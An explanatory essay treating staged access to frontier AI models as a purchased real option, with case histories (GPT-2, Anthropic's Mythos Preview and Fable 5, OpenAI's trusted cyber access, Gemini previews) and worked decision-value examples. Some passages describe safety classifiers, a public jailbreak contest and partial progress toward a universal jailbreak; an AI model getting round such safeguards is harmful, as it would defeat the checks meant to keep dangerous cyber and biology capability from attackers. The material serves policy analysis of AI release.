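# Valuing staged access to frontier AI models as a purchased option

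## What is staged access, and how have AI laboratories used it?

Staged access means giving a new artificial intelligence (AI) model to a limited group first and deciding later whether to release it widely. AI laboratories, the companies that train large models such as OpenAI's GPT series and Anthropic's Claude, have done this in various forms since 2019. They use it mostly for frontier models, the most capable systems of their day, because misuse of those models is hardest to predict and could do the most damage.

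The limited phase is expensive because customers who would have paid for the model cannot buy it, and the laboratory has to select, supply and supervise the few users it admits. People who would have benefited from the model also have to wait. In return, much like the buyer of an option, the laboratory learns more before committing itself and can still change its mind.

### A few words from finance

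An option is the right, but not the obligation, to take a step later. Suppose a builder pays a farmer £5,000 for the right to buy a field at an agreed price at any time in the next year. He will buy the field if the council grants planning permission. Otherwise, he loses the £5,000 but avoids owning a field he can't build on. The £5,000 is called the premium, and buying the field is called exercising the option. Economists call it a real option when the step is a business decision, such as opening a mine or launching a product, rather than a purchase of shares.

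A laboratory using staged access exercises its option when it releases the model widely. The option premium consists of the delayed benefits, lost revenue, running costs, and any harm the first users do with the model during the limited phase. This premium has no stated price, so its size has to be estimated.

Such a premium is most worthwhile when the step is hard to reverse. A laboratory that could undo a release without loss would release the model to everyone, watch what happened and withdraw it if things went badly. Irreversibility is the degree to which a release, or the harm it causes, cannot be undone. A release can be reversible even when its harm is not. For example, a company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers within hours, but it cannot retrieve hospital records that somebody has already stolen with the model's help.

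The hospital in that example may never have been a customer of the laboratory. Economists call harm to people outside a transaction an externality. The laboratory bears some of this harm through lawsuits, lost customers or new regulation, and the fraction it bears is called the internalised share. When that share is small, the laboratory pays for its own caution but most of the benefit goes to other people.

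### Five arrangements that share a name

People use "staged release", "limited preview" and "trusted access" loosely for arrangements that differ in what the laboratory can still take back. Much depends on who has the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, because anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

| Form | Who gets in first | What the laboratory withholds | Can it revoke access? |
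|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller versions first | Everyone | The larger, more capable versions | No, once it has published the weights |
| Hosted or "structured" access | Anyone who accepts the terms, or approved users only | The weights, and any uses the developer blocks | Yes |
| Invitation-only preview | Organisations the laboratory picks | The whole model, from everyone else | Yes, if the laboratory hosts the model |
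| Trusted access programme | Applicants who pass checks on identity and purpose | A more permissive version; the public may have a guarded one | Yes, user by user |
| Waitlist | Anyone, in turn | Only time | Yes, if the laboratory hosts the model |

The phrase "structured access" comes from the governance researcher Toby Shevlane, who observes in *Structured Access* (2022) that a model is both information, which people can copy, and a tool, which people can use. A developer can let people use the tool without giving them the information. This takes two sorts of control. Use controls determine who may use the model and for what. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering or rebuilding the model to escape the use controls. A developer who publishes the weights gives up the second sort and in practice loses the first as well, since users can retrain the model to do what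 its makers had trained it not to do.

Holding back part of the information does not help much either. Shevlane gives the example of DialoGPT, a chatbot whose output was often offensive. Microsoft researchers therefore published it without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users who found substitute code online could use the full model, and the rest could not use it at all.

A laboratory can host a model without staging access to it, either by opening it to everyone on the first day or by limiting it to approved users indefinitely. Hosting lets the laboratory reverse each widening of access, though not necessarily its effects, as long as the weights stay secure. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before a planned release of the weights, but the weights leaked 12 days into the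 hosted service.

In an invitation-only preview, the laboratory chooses who gets access, while a trusted access programme sets criteria and lets people apply. How users are chosen affects what anyone learns about the model. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) warns that outside auditors may fear losing their early access if they share unflattering results, and proposes that a neutral board pick the early users instead.

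Waitlists differ from other forms of staged access because the laboratory has usually already decided to serve everybody but is short of computing capacity. Anything it learns about safety while people wait is incidental.

### GPT-2, February to November 2019

The first well-known case of staged access was GPT-2, which OpenAI announced on 14 February 2019. The model was trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. It could write coherent paragraphs on most topics, though it sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water. OpenAI wrote in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would not release the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the weights). It feared that people would use the model to produce misleading news, impersonate others online, fill social media with abuse, and automate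 spam and phishing. It instead released a version about a twelfth of the size.

OpenAI called the decision an experiment and admitted it was not sure the decision was right. It acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the work, but hoped to limit how many organisations could do so at first and to allow more time for discussion. It set no schedule but promised to return to the subject in six months. MIT Technology Review reported that some researchers saw the decision as a smart precaution and others saw it as a publicity stunt.

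The term "staged release" arrived in May, when OpenAI turned the refusal into a sequence. It defined the term as the gradual release of a family of models over time. The sizes went out as follows (OpenAI first labelled the two smallest 117 and 345 million, and later corrected the figures):

- February: 124 million parameters.
- May: 355 million, with a dataset of text written by all four sizes, so that others could build detectors.
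- August: 774 million, with a template legal agreement for sharing unreleased models.
- November: the full 1.5 billion, with the code of a detection model.

Anyone could download each version as it appeared. OpenAI also gave research partners the unreleased sizes, under a non-commercial agreement or through a secure interface. It could therefore learn from how the public used the weaker models and from experts' tests of the strong one.

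*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes what OpenAI learned about the misuse of GPT-2. The team sorted potential offenders into low-skilled people with few resources, moderately skilled programmers who might build something like a spam tool, and "advanced persistent threats", which are well-funded groups that often work for states. They then monitored public websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements. Some people there discussed using GPT-2 for harm, but they showed little technical understanding, and the discussion had declined by mid-May, which suggested that press coverage had prompted it. By November the team had seen nobody write code or documentation for using the model in spam or phishing. They concluded that the danger from less skilled actors was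 "not as immediate as we previously thought".

This evidence is informative but narrow, because monitoring forums detects only people who post on them. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that state-level groups are much harder to observe and that their silence proved little. The public had also been using the smaller models, and the absence of misuse with a weak model is limited evidence about how people would use a strong one.

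The partners' work partly filled that gap. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of news stories written by different sizes of GPT-2. OpenAI reported average scores of 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. The company wrote that the small increase at the last step made it more inclined to release the full model. This is the clearest example in OpenAI's publications on GPT-2 of a finding from the limited phase influencing the release decision that followed.

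OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model despite other findings that weighed against release. A terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute retrained GPT-2 on extremist writing and got usable propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, but OpenAI had estimated in August that a working system would likely need 99.9% or better.

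In August OpenAI wrote that a partner's finding, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter model, might change its release plans. But by then it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and two researchers at Brown University published a similar model of their own. By November other organisations had released larger models, and OpenAI said it was continuing partly to give the community a test case of a complete staged release. The option had lost most of its value by the time OpenAI exercised it, because withholding the model would no longer have kept much from anyone.

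Solaiman and colleagues also reported that they found it hard to weigh harms against benefits before publication, and asked for "principled decision-making frameworks". They had delayed the full release by nine months without a method for judging whether that was too long or too short.

### Claude Mythos Preview, 2026

Seven years later, Anthropic had a model that was much more immediately useful to criminals. Claude Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model that turned out to be exceptionally good at finding software flaws and writing exploits, the programs that take advantage of them. Anthropic's staff began using an early version on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review to check that it would not damage the company's own systems. It was the first time Anthropic had held such a review before internal use.

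On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would not release Mythos Preview generally. *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and adds more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use the model to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source code. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the effort, which gives part of this premium a dollar value.

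Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical document that accompanied Mythos Preview, explains why the company chose not to release the model. Mythos Preview could find and exploit "zero-day" flaws, those that a program's own developers do not know about, in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. This ability is valuable to defenders, but with broad access it could equally speed up attacks. A footnote adds that the decision did not follow from the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules on what safety measures a model requires. Those rules would have allowed Anthropic to release the model.

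Observers again suspected that the restriction was marketing, or at least noticed that it was useful as marketing. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, remarked that calling a model too dangerous to release is a good way to create buzz, but he agreed with the company's decision. He had checked one of the advertised discoveries, a flaw in the OpenBSD operating system, and found the fix in the public record, surrounded by 27-year-old code. He also quoted Anthropic's test on the Firefox browser, in which the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, produced working exploits twice in several hundred attempts and Mythos Preview produced them 181 times. This evidence of danger was much firmer than OpenAI's in 2019, which was mostly extrapolation.

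Anthropic was keeping open the option to let users deploy "Mythos-class" models at scale, which was its stated goal. It had no plan to release Mythos Preview itself. It first needed safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous output, and it meant to try them on a less capable Opus model before using them with Mythos-class models. The delay gave Anthropic time to build those safeguards and other people time to fix their software, as well as information about the model's behaviour. OpenAI's delay with GPT-2 was also meant to do more than provide information, since the company hoped to give researchers and the public time to adapt.

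The first update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), dated 22 May, said that the programme's partners were finding flaws faster than anyone could repair them, and that no company had safeguards strong enough for a public release. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), dated 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Each had to meet security requirements before it got access. Anthropic expected many other developers to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, and repeated that it had not yet developed the safeguards needed for general access.

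One week later, on 9 June, it released Claude Fable 5 to the public. That was 63 days after the original announcement.

Anthropic said on June 2 that the necessary safeguards did not exist, but on June 9 it judged them "robust enough for a general release". Most likely, the company lowered its demands on precision. In the earlier statement, it had described the difficulty as making safeguards both strong and precise. With Fable 5, it settled for strong safeguards and said openly that it had accepted overly broad blocking to release the model sooner.

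Separate AI systems called classifiers monitor requests to Fable 5. When one detects a request that concerns cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities into a competing one, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user gets a notice. In Anthropic's early data, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. The safeguards for biology and chemistry were especially broad and caught most requests in those fields, including harmless ones. In more than 1,000 hours of a public contest, nobody found a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats all the safeguards, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic aimed to make universal jailbreaks slow and costly enough that it could catch them before anyone used them at scale, but it did not expect to rule them out.

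On the same day, organisations that already had Mythos Preview could move to Claude Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some of the safeguards lifted. The public therefore received something different from what the partners had been testing, which makes it harder to claim that the limited phase had shown the public product to be safe. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* noted that in under three months the company had gone from considering no existing safeguards sufficient to selling a public version.

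Anthropic also staged access to Fable 5 by payment plan, to ration computing capacity rather than to guard against hackers. Customers who paid by usage got full access immediately. Those on flat-rate subscriptions had access until 22 June, after which they would need to buy credits until Anthropic had more capacity.

Soon after the launch, the US government issued an export control directive, and Anthropic suspended access to both models. It later restored them, with Mythos 5 returning first to US organisations that the government had approved. Anthropic could comply with the directive only because it had kept control of the weights. No government could have recalled GPT-2 in this way once its weights were public.

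By autumn the emergency programme had become routine. On 6 October Anthropic opened an expanded Cyber Verification Program, with three tiers that security teams can apply to join, and moved the Glasswing members into one of them. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, by November Mythos 5.2 and the public Fable 5.2 were again the same underlying model, and only organisations that passed the company's checks for cyber defence or the life sciences could use it as Mythos.

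### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

In February 2026, two months before Glasswing, OpenAI published *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model it described as its most capable yet for cybersecurity. A request to find vulnerabilities in a piece of code looks the same whether it comes from the code's owner or an attacker, so safeguards that block attackers also frustrate owners. OpenAI therefore checked who was asking and relaxed the restrictions for people who could show that they did defensive work. A smaller group could ask for an invitation to use even more permissive models.

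A week after the Mythos announcement, OpenAI expanded the scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and offered those in the highest tiers GPT-5.4-Cyber, a variant it had trained to refuse less. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described the change as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI called it neither practical nor appropriate to choose defenders centrally, a criticism apparently aimed at Glasswing and its list of partners.

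Vaughan (2026), in *GPT-5.5-Cyber and Codex CLI*, lists four levels of access to the GPT-5.5 generation: ordinary users with no checks, verified individuals, verified organisations, and an invitation-only programme for security researchers. The last level gives access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, the most permissive model. According to Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Expands Trusted Access For Cyber With GPT-5.5 And GPT-5.5-Cyber Launch*, OpenAI recommended the ordinary GPT-5.5 for most security work and kept GPT-5.5-Cyber for a smaller set of highly verified defenders, so someone still has to decide who qualifies.

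In April, OpenAI let the public use its general model, with safeguards, and had only to decide how widely to release the permissive variant. Anthropic had withheld even its general model, which cost it more and left it with more to decide. Since June, with Fable open to the public and Mythos available only to users who pass checks, the two arrangements have looked much alike.

### What "staged release" means now

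In 2019, each stage was a different size of model. Everyone got the same access at the same time, each step was permanent, and the sequence ended with the public release of the complete model. In 2023, *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* still described a similar process, defining it as release in stages or gradually "over a predetermined amount of time".

By 2026, laboratories defined stages by class of user. The strongest model exists from the start, but who may use it, and with which safeguards, varies by stage. This has made the limited phase more informative in one respect, because the first users handle that model instead of a weaker one. It has also made access easier to withdraw. But the stages no longer follow a schedule. Neither Glasswing nor Trusted Access for Cyber began with a date for giving everybody the unrestricted version, and for some capabilities there may never be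 one. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes that access to the most capable systems should depend on legitimate need, with "identity, logging, and revocation", and that nobody should build or deploy a system above a certain ceiling.

That proposal describes a permanent licence, which is a different purchase from an option on wide release. Anthropic's intentions for Mythos are harder to classify. When it launched Mythos 5, it spoke of widening access in the future, and it has since given access to more organisations and professions. But it has not said what it would need to learn before removing the checks.

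## In what sense does a limited release buy an option?

A laboratory that has finished training a model can release it to everyone, withhold it, or give it to a limited group and decide later whether to release it widely. An example with invented numbers shows when the limited phase is worthwhile. The numbers include benefits and harms to everyone, not only to the laboratory.

### A worked example

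Wide release of the model would bring a benefit of 100. There is a 0.2 probability that the model is harmful, in which case release would also cause harm of 400, for a net loss of 300. Releasing now is therefore worth 100 − 0.2 × 400 = 20 on average, and withholding is worth 0. If those were the only choices, the laboratory should release the model.

The limited phase costs 10. If the model is harmful, the phase reveals this with probability 0.6. If the model is harmless, it never raises a false alarm. The laboratory releases the model unless it has found the harm, so there are three possible outcomes:

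| The model is | The limited phase gives | Probability | The laboratory | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | An all-clear | 0.80 | Releases | 100 |
| Harmful | An all-clear | 0.08 | Releases | −300 |
| Harmful | An alarm | 0.12 | Withholds | 0 |

The average is 80 − 24 + 0 = 56. After the cost of 10, staging is worth 46, more than twice as much as releasing now.

In decision analysis, the "value of information" is the benefit of learning how an uncertainty turns out before having to choose, as *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* explains. Here it is 56 − 20 = 36, which is the most anyone should pay for the limited phase. Perfect information would be worth 80 − 20 = 60, because a laboratory that always found the harm would release only harmless models and get 0.8 × 100 = 80.

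Of every 88 models that get the all-clear, 8 are harmful. The laboratory therefore still runs a risk of about one in eleven when it releases, roughly half the risk it faced before the phase.

A limited release can be worth buying even if it misses most harmful models. Catching a harmful model saves 300, and one model in five is harmful, so the information is worth 60 times the probability that a given harmful model is caught. The limited release costs 10, so it is worthwhile if that probability exceeds 1/6. If it cost 30, it would have to catch more than half of harmful models.

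False alarms would make the information less valuable, because each one forfeits a benefit of 100. If the phase wrongly flagged a harmless model as harmful with probability *f*, the information would be worth 36 − 80*f*. Staging would no longer be worthwhile once *f* reached about a third. At 0.45 the information would be worth nothing, and the laboratory might as well ignore the alarm.

### When information is worth nothing

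Information has no value in this sense if no result would change the decision. If the harm were 80 instead of 400, the laboratory would do better to release even a model it knew to be harmful, because the benefit of 100 is larger. It might learn a lot from the limited phase, but it would release the model whatever it learned, so it would give up 10 without gaining anything.

The phase also doesn't help if the laboratory thinks the model is too likely to be harmful. The following table uses the earlier harm of 400 and the same test, and varies only the probability that the model is harmful.

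| Probability of harm | Release now | Value of the information | Staging, after its cost | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 92 | 3.6 | 85.6 | Release now |
| 0.20 | 20 | 36 | 46 | Stage |
| 0.35 | −40 | 23 | 13 | Stage |
| 0.50 | −100 | 0 | −10 | Withhold |

In the last row, without a test, the laboratory would withhold the model. An all-clear would lower the probability of harm from 50% to about 29%, but release would still lose money on average, so the laboratory would withhold the model anyway. The limited phase is worth buying only when the probability of harm before the test is between about 6% and 41%.

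More uncertainty does not always make information more valuable. The test is worthless at a probability of one half, where a yes-or-no question is most uncertain. Bickel (2008), in *The Relationship Between Perfect and Imperfect Information in a Two-Action Risk-Sensitive Problem*, remarks that general claims about what drives the value of information have been hard to formulate, and that counterexamples have disproved some of them.

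The value of a preview also depends on the laboratory's attitude to risk. In the example, a loss of 300 is exactly three times as bad as a loss of 100. A laboratory more averse to large losses might refuse to release the model even after an all-clear, because a one in eleven chance of disaster would remain. Caution is therefore not always a reason to buy a preview, since a sufficiently cautious laboratory would withhold the model whatever the preview found, and the preview would be worth nothing to it.

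To say what a limited phase is worth, then, a laboratory has to specify what it would do without one and which findings would change that plan, rather than just say that it expects to learn a lot.

### Waiting and paying to learn

A fourth choice, which also keeps the option open, is to keep the model in-house for a while and decide later. Adner and Levinthal (2004), in *What Is Not a Real Option*, call this "wait and see", as opposed to "act and see", where what a firm learns depends on what it does. The holder of a share option learns passively, because the share price moves whether or not he watches it. A laboratory that admits users learns actively, because it pays or supports them and their work produces knowledge that would not otherwise exist.

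A laboratory that waits can still learn from further tests and from any relevant work that outside researchers publish in the meantime. This is lab learning, which needs no public use. A limited release provides a little learning by use, which requires people to work with the model.

A limited phase should therefore often be compared with waiting. Suppose that waiting costs 6 in delayed benefits, and that the laboratory's own tests would catch a harmful model in that time with probability 0.2. Waiting is then worth 20 + 12 − 6 = 26, against 46 for the limited phase. Involving users costs 4 more than waiting but provides information worth 24 more. If the laboratory's own tests would catch the harm with probability 0.55, however, waiting would be worth 47, slightly more than the limited phase.

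### "Pilot Early, Commit Late"

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) uses a formal model to compare acting, waiting and paying to learn. The model covers a company deciding whether to build AI into its operations, not a laboratory releasing an AI model. Tewari works for a firm that invests in AI companies. The paper's numbers are illustrations, not estimates.

The model has two dates. AI technology is at a level *m*₀ today and will be at some uncertain level *M* at the second date, which on average is higher. A company with organisational skill *k* earns *A* × *k* × *m* from using technology of level *m*, where *A* measures how important the task is. Installing a full system costs *I*, which the company cannot get back. It has three choices today:

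- **Deploy.** The company pays *I* and starts earning. It also gains some skill from running the system. But it built the system around today's technology, so it captures only a fraction ρ of any later improvement.
- **Wait.** The company spends nothing, sees how good the technology has become, and installs it only if the earnings would exceed *I*.
- **Pilot.** The company pays a smaller sum *p* and earns nothing for now. Its skill rises by ℓ. At the second date it sees the technology and installs it only if that pays.

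Both waiting and piloting leave the company free to walk away. The pilot also builds skill, which makes a later installation more profitable and may make it worthwhile when it otherwise would not be. Tewari shows that a pilot is at least as good as waiting exactly when *p* is no greater than the expected increase in the value of the later decision, discounted to today. The formula does not include the number of people in the pilot or how polished its demonstrations are. If the company learns only how to use one model's interface, and that interface is gone by the second date, ℓ is close to zero.

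In one of Tewari's numerical cases, the technology level is 1 today and is expected to reach 1.8. If the installed system captures a fifth of later improvements, the pilot is worth 0.117, waiting is worth 0.014, and deploying immediately is worth −0.098. If it captures four fifths, deploying immediately is worth 0.358 and the other two values stay the same. A company that can upgrade what it installs can therefore have good reason to commit immediately, even when technology is improving fast.

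Wider uncertainty about *M*, with the same average, makes waiting and piloting more valuable but does not change the value of deploying. A company that can still decline the system avoids the bad outcomes and keeps the good ones, while one that has already installed it takes both.

### What carries over to a laboratory

Uncertainty has the same effect in the release example. If the expected harm stays at 80 but comes from a rarer and larger disaster, with a probability of 0.1 and a harm of 800, releasing now is still worth 20, but the information is worth 42 instead of 36. If the harm is 200 with a probability of 0.4, the information is worth only 24. For a given expected harm, a limited phase is therefore most valuable when the danger is a rare catastrophe. This assumes that the phase detects rare catastrophes as easily as smaller, more frequent harms, which seems doubtful with a small group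 of users.

Tewari's fraction ρ also roughly corresponds to how much a laboratory can still do about a model after releasing it. Suppose the laboratory hosts the model and withdraws it as soon as harm appears, and that by then a harmful model has produced a benefit of 25 and a harm of 100. Releasing now is then worth 80 − 0.2 × 75 = 65. The limited phase would prevent an average loss of 9, which is less than the value given up by running it. A laboratory that publishes the weights cannot withdraw the model, so it needs the limited phase more.

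Other parts of Tewari's model do not transfer to a limited release. In Tewari's setting, every company sees *M* at the second date whether or not it ran a pilot, which resolves the main uncertainty, but nobody finds out how criminals would use an unreleased AI model just by waiting. The pilot also gives the company a known amount of skill and no information about whether the project is a good idea. Tewari lists this as a limitation and suggests adding uncertain signals. The release example makes the opposite simplification, because its limited phase produces only a signal.

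A limited release can produce direct benefits as well as information about whether to release the model more widely. Anthropic reported that the partners in Project Glasswing had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws with Claude Mythos Preview within about two months. Finding those flaws was useful even if the company learned nothing from it about whether to release the model, so a full valuation would count that benefit separately from the information.

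A company that installs a bad system mostly wastes its own money, while much of the harm from a bad release falls on people other than the developer. Tewari also leaves out strategic competition, except for a fixed cost that one can subtract from the value of delay.

### The objection that staging is not enough

Managers like the language of real options because it justifies spending on projects with uncertain returns. Adner and Levinthal object that they use it too freely. A firm that invests in steps, however small, holds an option only if it might really stop partway. Otherwise it has committed to the full cost and is just spreading out the payments.

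The holder of a financial option cannot affect the value of the underlying share, and can read that value from the market at any moment. The contract also has an expiry date, so it is clear when to decide and what to decide. A firm developing a new product has no market price to read and no expiry date. Its own efforts change the product's value, and it has to judge for itself how development is going.

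A firm also faces what Adner and Levinthal call the "impossibility of proving failure". It can prove that a product sells by selling it, but poor sales show only that this version failed with these customers by this date. Someone can always propose trying another version or other customers, and that person is often the manager whose career depends on the project. Adner and Levinthal distinguish executives, who hold options on many projects, from the manager of a single project, whose own project is the option and who does not want it to expire. At one technology firm, they found a list called "death row" of projects that the firm had formally agreed should end but repeatedly allowed to continue.

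A laboratory has a similar problem with safeguards. Breaking one safeguard does not prove that a better one is impossible, so the people building it can always ask for another month. A preview without incidents does not prove that a model is safe either. An undecided laboratory could therefore keep a preview open indefinitely, or release the model because everyone had been preparing to and no finding had clearly ruled it out. The laboratory also picks the users and decides what to monitor, so its wishes can influence the evidence far more than an investor's wishes can influence a share price.

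Adner and Levinthal's remedy is to fix milestones, strict deadlines and a narrow definition of the project at the start. They admit that a firm that follows these rules rigidly will abandon some projects just as they lead to something valuable that nobody had planned for.

Kogut and Kulatilaka (2004), in *Real options pricing and organizations*, thought the objection overstated. They replied that firms that ignored option-like investments would suffer, so organisations invent rules of thumb to counter their biases. Adner and Levinthal (2004), in *Real options and real tradeoffs*, answered that their critics were treating the problem as an implementation detail and overlooking the drawbacks of strict rules.

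A fixed list of reasons for stopping a release can omit dangers that nobody foresaw. If a laboratory's rule is to stop only for cyberattacks, and the first users discover that the model gives dangerous medical advice, the laboratory should not ignore them. It would be better to settle in advance when the decision will be made and who will make it, and leave the list of reasons for stopping open.

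### Three tests for a preview

Tewari, citing Adner and Levinthal, writes that an option needs a credible right, a bounded downside and a meaningful later decision. A limited release meets these conditions if the laboratory could really stop, can limit its losses during the limited phase, and has stated when and on what evidence it will decide.

Previews whose wide release is already promised do badly on the first test. On 26 June 2026 OpenAI began a limited preview of its GPT-5.6 models, at the US government's request. OpenAI gave the prices in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) and said it planned to make the models generally available "in the coming weeks". It also wrote that this sort of process should not become the long-term default. About 20 partners took part, each with the government's approval, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved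 partners in restricted preview*. OpenAI wrote only that it had shared their participation with the government. Mehrotra (2026), in *You’ll finally be able to try OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna*, reported that the public release would follow on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

Google has done much the same. *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the company gave Gemini 4 Argon to approved cybersecurity partners on 30 September and opened it more widely on 13 October. Google then gave Gemini 4 Carbon to selected defenders on 28 October, with launch prices, and promised a broad release "as soon as possible" after gathering feedback and improving the guardrails. That release came on 10 November (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*).

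All three of these previews lasted exactly 13 days. Their lengths would probably have varied if the laboratories had been waiting for particular findings. Three cases are not many, but the laboratories seem to have set the length in advance.

In the worked example, a laboratory that will release the model regardless of what it finds gets 20 − 10 = 10 from the limited phase and would do better to release at once. That conclusion is too harsh on OpenAI and Google, because a preview can change how a laboratory releases a model even when the decision to release is already made. OpenAI said it wanted to find out whether its safeguards stopped legitimate users from finishing normal work, and to reduce needless blocks before the wider release. Google said it would work on its guardrails.

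Suppose now that a laboratory which has found the harm can sometimes repair it before the release date, with probability *r*, at a cost of 30, so that the repaired model is worth 70. A laboratory bound by its promise then gets 10 + 44.4*r* from staging, while one that can also stop gets 46 + 8.4*r*. The right to stop is worth the difference, 36 × (1 − *r*), which is nothing if every problem has a quick repair, 9 if three quarters do, and 36 if none do. A promised release date is therefore fairly harmless when the open questions concern overcautious filters, but a bad idea when the preview might reveal a danger that nobody can repair in two weeks.

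A laboratory can break a promise, but the promise adds a penalty for stopping. If OpenAI's partners had discovered something terrible in the first week, the company would presumably have postponed the release. In the example, if breaking the promise meant a loss of 50 from embarrassment and angry customers, the laboratory should still stop after an alarm, and staging would be worth 40 instead of 46. The promise does more damage when the evidence is ambiguous, or when the laboratory itself bears only part of the harm, because the wish to avoid embarrassment may then lead it to go ahead.

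OpenAI committed itself to much less with Voice Engine, a model that can imitate a person's voice from a 15-second recording. When the company previewed it in 2024, it said that small tests and public discussion would inform its decision about "whether and how" to deploy the technology at scale (quoted in FlowingData, 2024). It had planned to offer the tool to as many as 100 developers, but cut this to about 10 after hearing from policymakers, educators and others (The Japan Times, 2024). Information did change that decision, but it came from consultation before the preview rather than from users. That June, *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (OpenAI, 2024) still left open whether the company would ever deploy the model widely. Voice Engine passes the first test, but OpenAI had set neither a date nor a criterion for deciding.

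Mythos Preview also passes the first test, since Anthropic had no plan to release it generally. Anthropic made the release of similar models depend on better safeguards, and a stated condition is better than none. But it did not say how strong the safeguards had to be, so in June it could decide for itself that they were good enough. By Adner and Levinthal's standards, this is weak discipline because the option holder can reinterpret the condition at the last minute.

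All of these previews do better on the second test, because the laboratories host the models and can cut off users, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5 under the export control directive. The loss still has no firm upper limit. For example, a 5% chance that someone steals the model during the limited phase and causes the full harm with it would add 0.05 × 0.2 × 400 = 4 to a premium of 10. Publishing the weights in stages, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, fails this test at every step.

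Outsiders may find it hard to tell from announcements whether a laboratory would really stop. Adner and Levinthal suggest looking at behaviour instead, because firms that truly manage their projects as options should abandon more of them, and sooner. GPT-5.6, Argon and Carbon all went from preview to planned wide release, but this proves little so far. In the worked example, only 12% of previews would raise an alarm, so even if every laboratory were fully prepared to stop, three previews in a row would all end in release about two-thirds of the time.

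## When do economic models favour delay, and when faster release?

The worked example assumed a cost for the limited phase and a rate at which it catches harmful models. Economists have studied the more general question of when to delay a step that is beneficial on average but hard to reverse. Applied to AI, their economic models give answers ranging from decades of delay to immediate release to everyone. The answers differ mainly because the models make different assumptions about how fast a project loses value during a delay, whether the step can be reversed, and how people learn about harm.

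### How far above break-even

McDonald and Siegel (1986), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, showed that an investor who cannot get the money back and could invest later should wait until a project's value exceeds its cost by some margin. Investing now gives up the chance to see how the project's value develops, and that chance is worth something. The textbook rule of investing in anything worth more than it costs is therefore wrong for this investor. McDonald and Siegel found that, with reasonable inputs, the investor should wait until the project is worth twice what it costs.

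Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's book *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994) gives the rule in its best-known form. With the letters changed slightly, it is to invest as soon as

*V* ≥ *b*/(*b* − 1) × *I*

where *V* is what the finished project would be worth today and *I* is the cost that the investor cannot recover. The number *b* is the percentage by which the right to invest gains value when *V* rises by 1%. It comes from three inputs:

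*b* = ½ − (*r* − *w*)/*s*² + √[((*r* − *w*)/*s*² − ½)² + 2*r*/*s*²]

- *r* is the interest rate.
- *w* is the yearly loss from waiting, as a share of the project's value. If the value stays flat and the interest rate is 4%, the loss is 4%, because the same sum arrives a year later. If the product also goes out of date, the loss is larger.
- *s* is the volatility, which measures how far the project's value moves in a typical year. Technically, it is the standard deviation of the yearly percentage changes.

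With an interest rate of 4%, the rule gives these results:

| Yearly loss from waiting | Volatility | *b* | Invest when value is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 20% | 2.00 | 2.00 × cost |
| 4% | 100% | 1.07 | 14.4 × cost |
| 50% | 20% | 24.1 | 1.04 × cost |
| 50% | 100% | 1.96 | 2.04 × cost |

An AI model that newer ones soon overtake might lose 50% of its value for each year of waiting. At that rate, with volatility of 20%, the rule is almost the textbook one of releasing once value exceeds cost. But if the model loses value at the same rate and its value is so uncertain that it could easily double or halve within a year, the required ratio of value to cost returns to about 2, because wider uncertainty makes waiting more valuable, as in Tewari's model.

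The rule can also apply to public decisions. McDonald and Siegel (1982), the working-paper version, opens with a government considering a canal through Everglades National Park, and counts the lost park as part of the canal's cost. If we count the expected harm from releasing an AI model in the same way, the earlier example has a benefit of 100 and a cost of 80, a ratio of 1.25. That ratio justifies release in the row of the table where the model becomes outdated quickly and its value is fairly predictable, but not in the other three rows. A laboratory can look up the interest rate, but it has to guess how quickly the model will become outdated and how predictable its value is, and the answer depends mainly on those two guesses.

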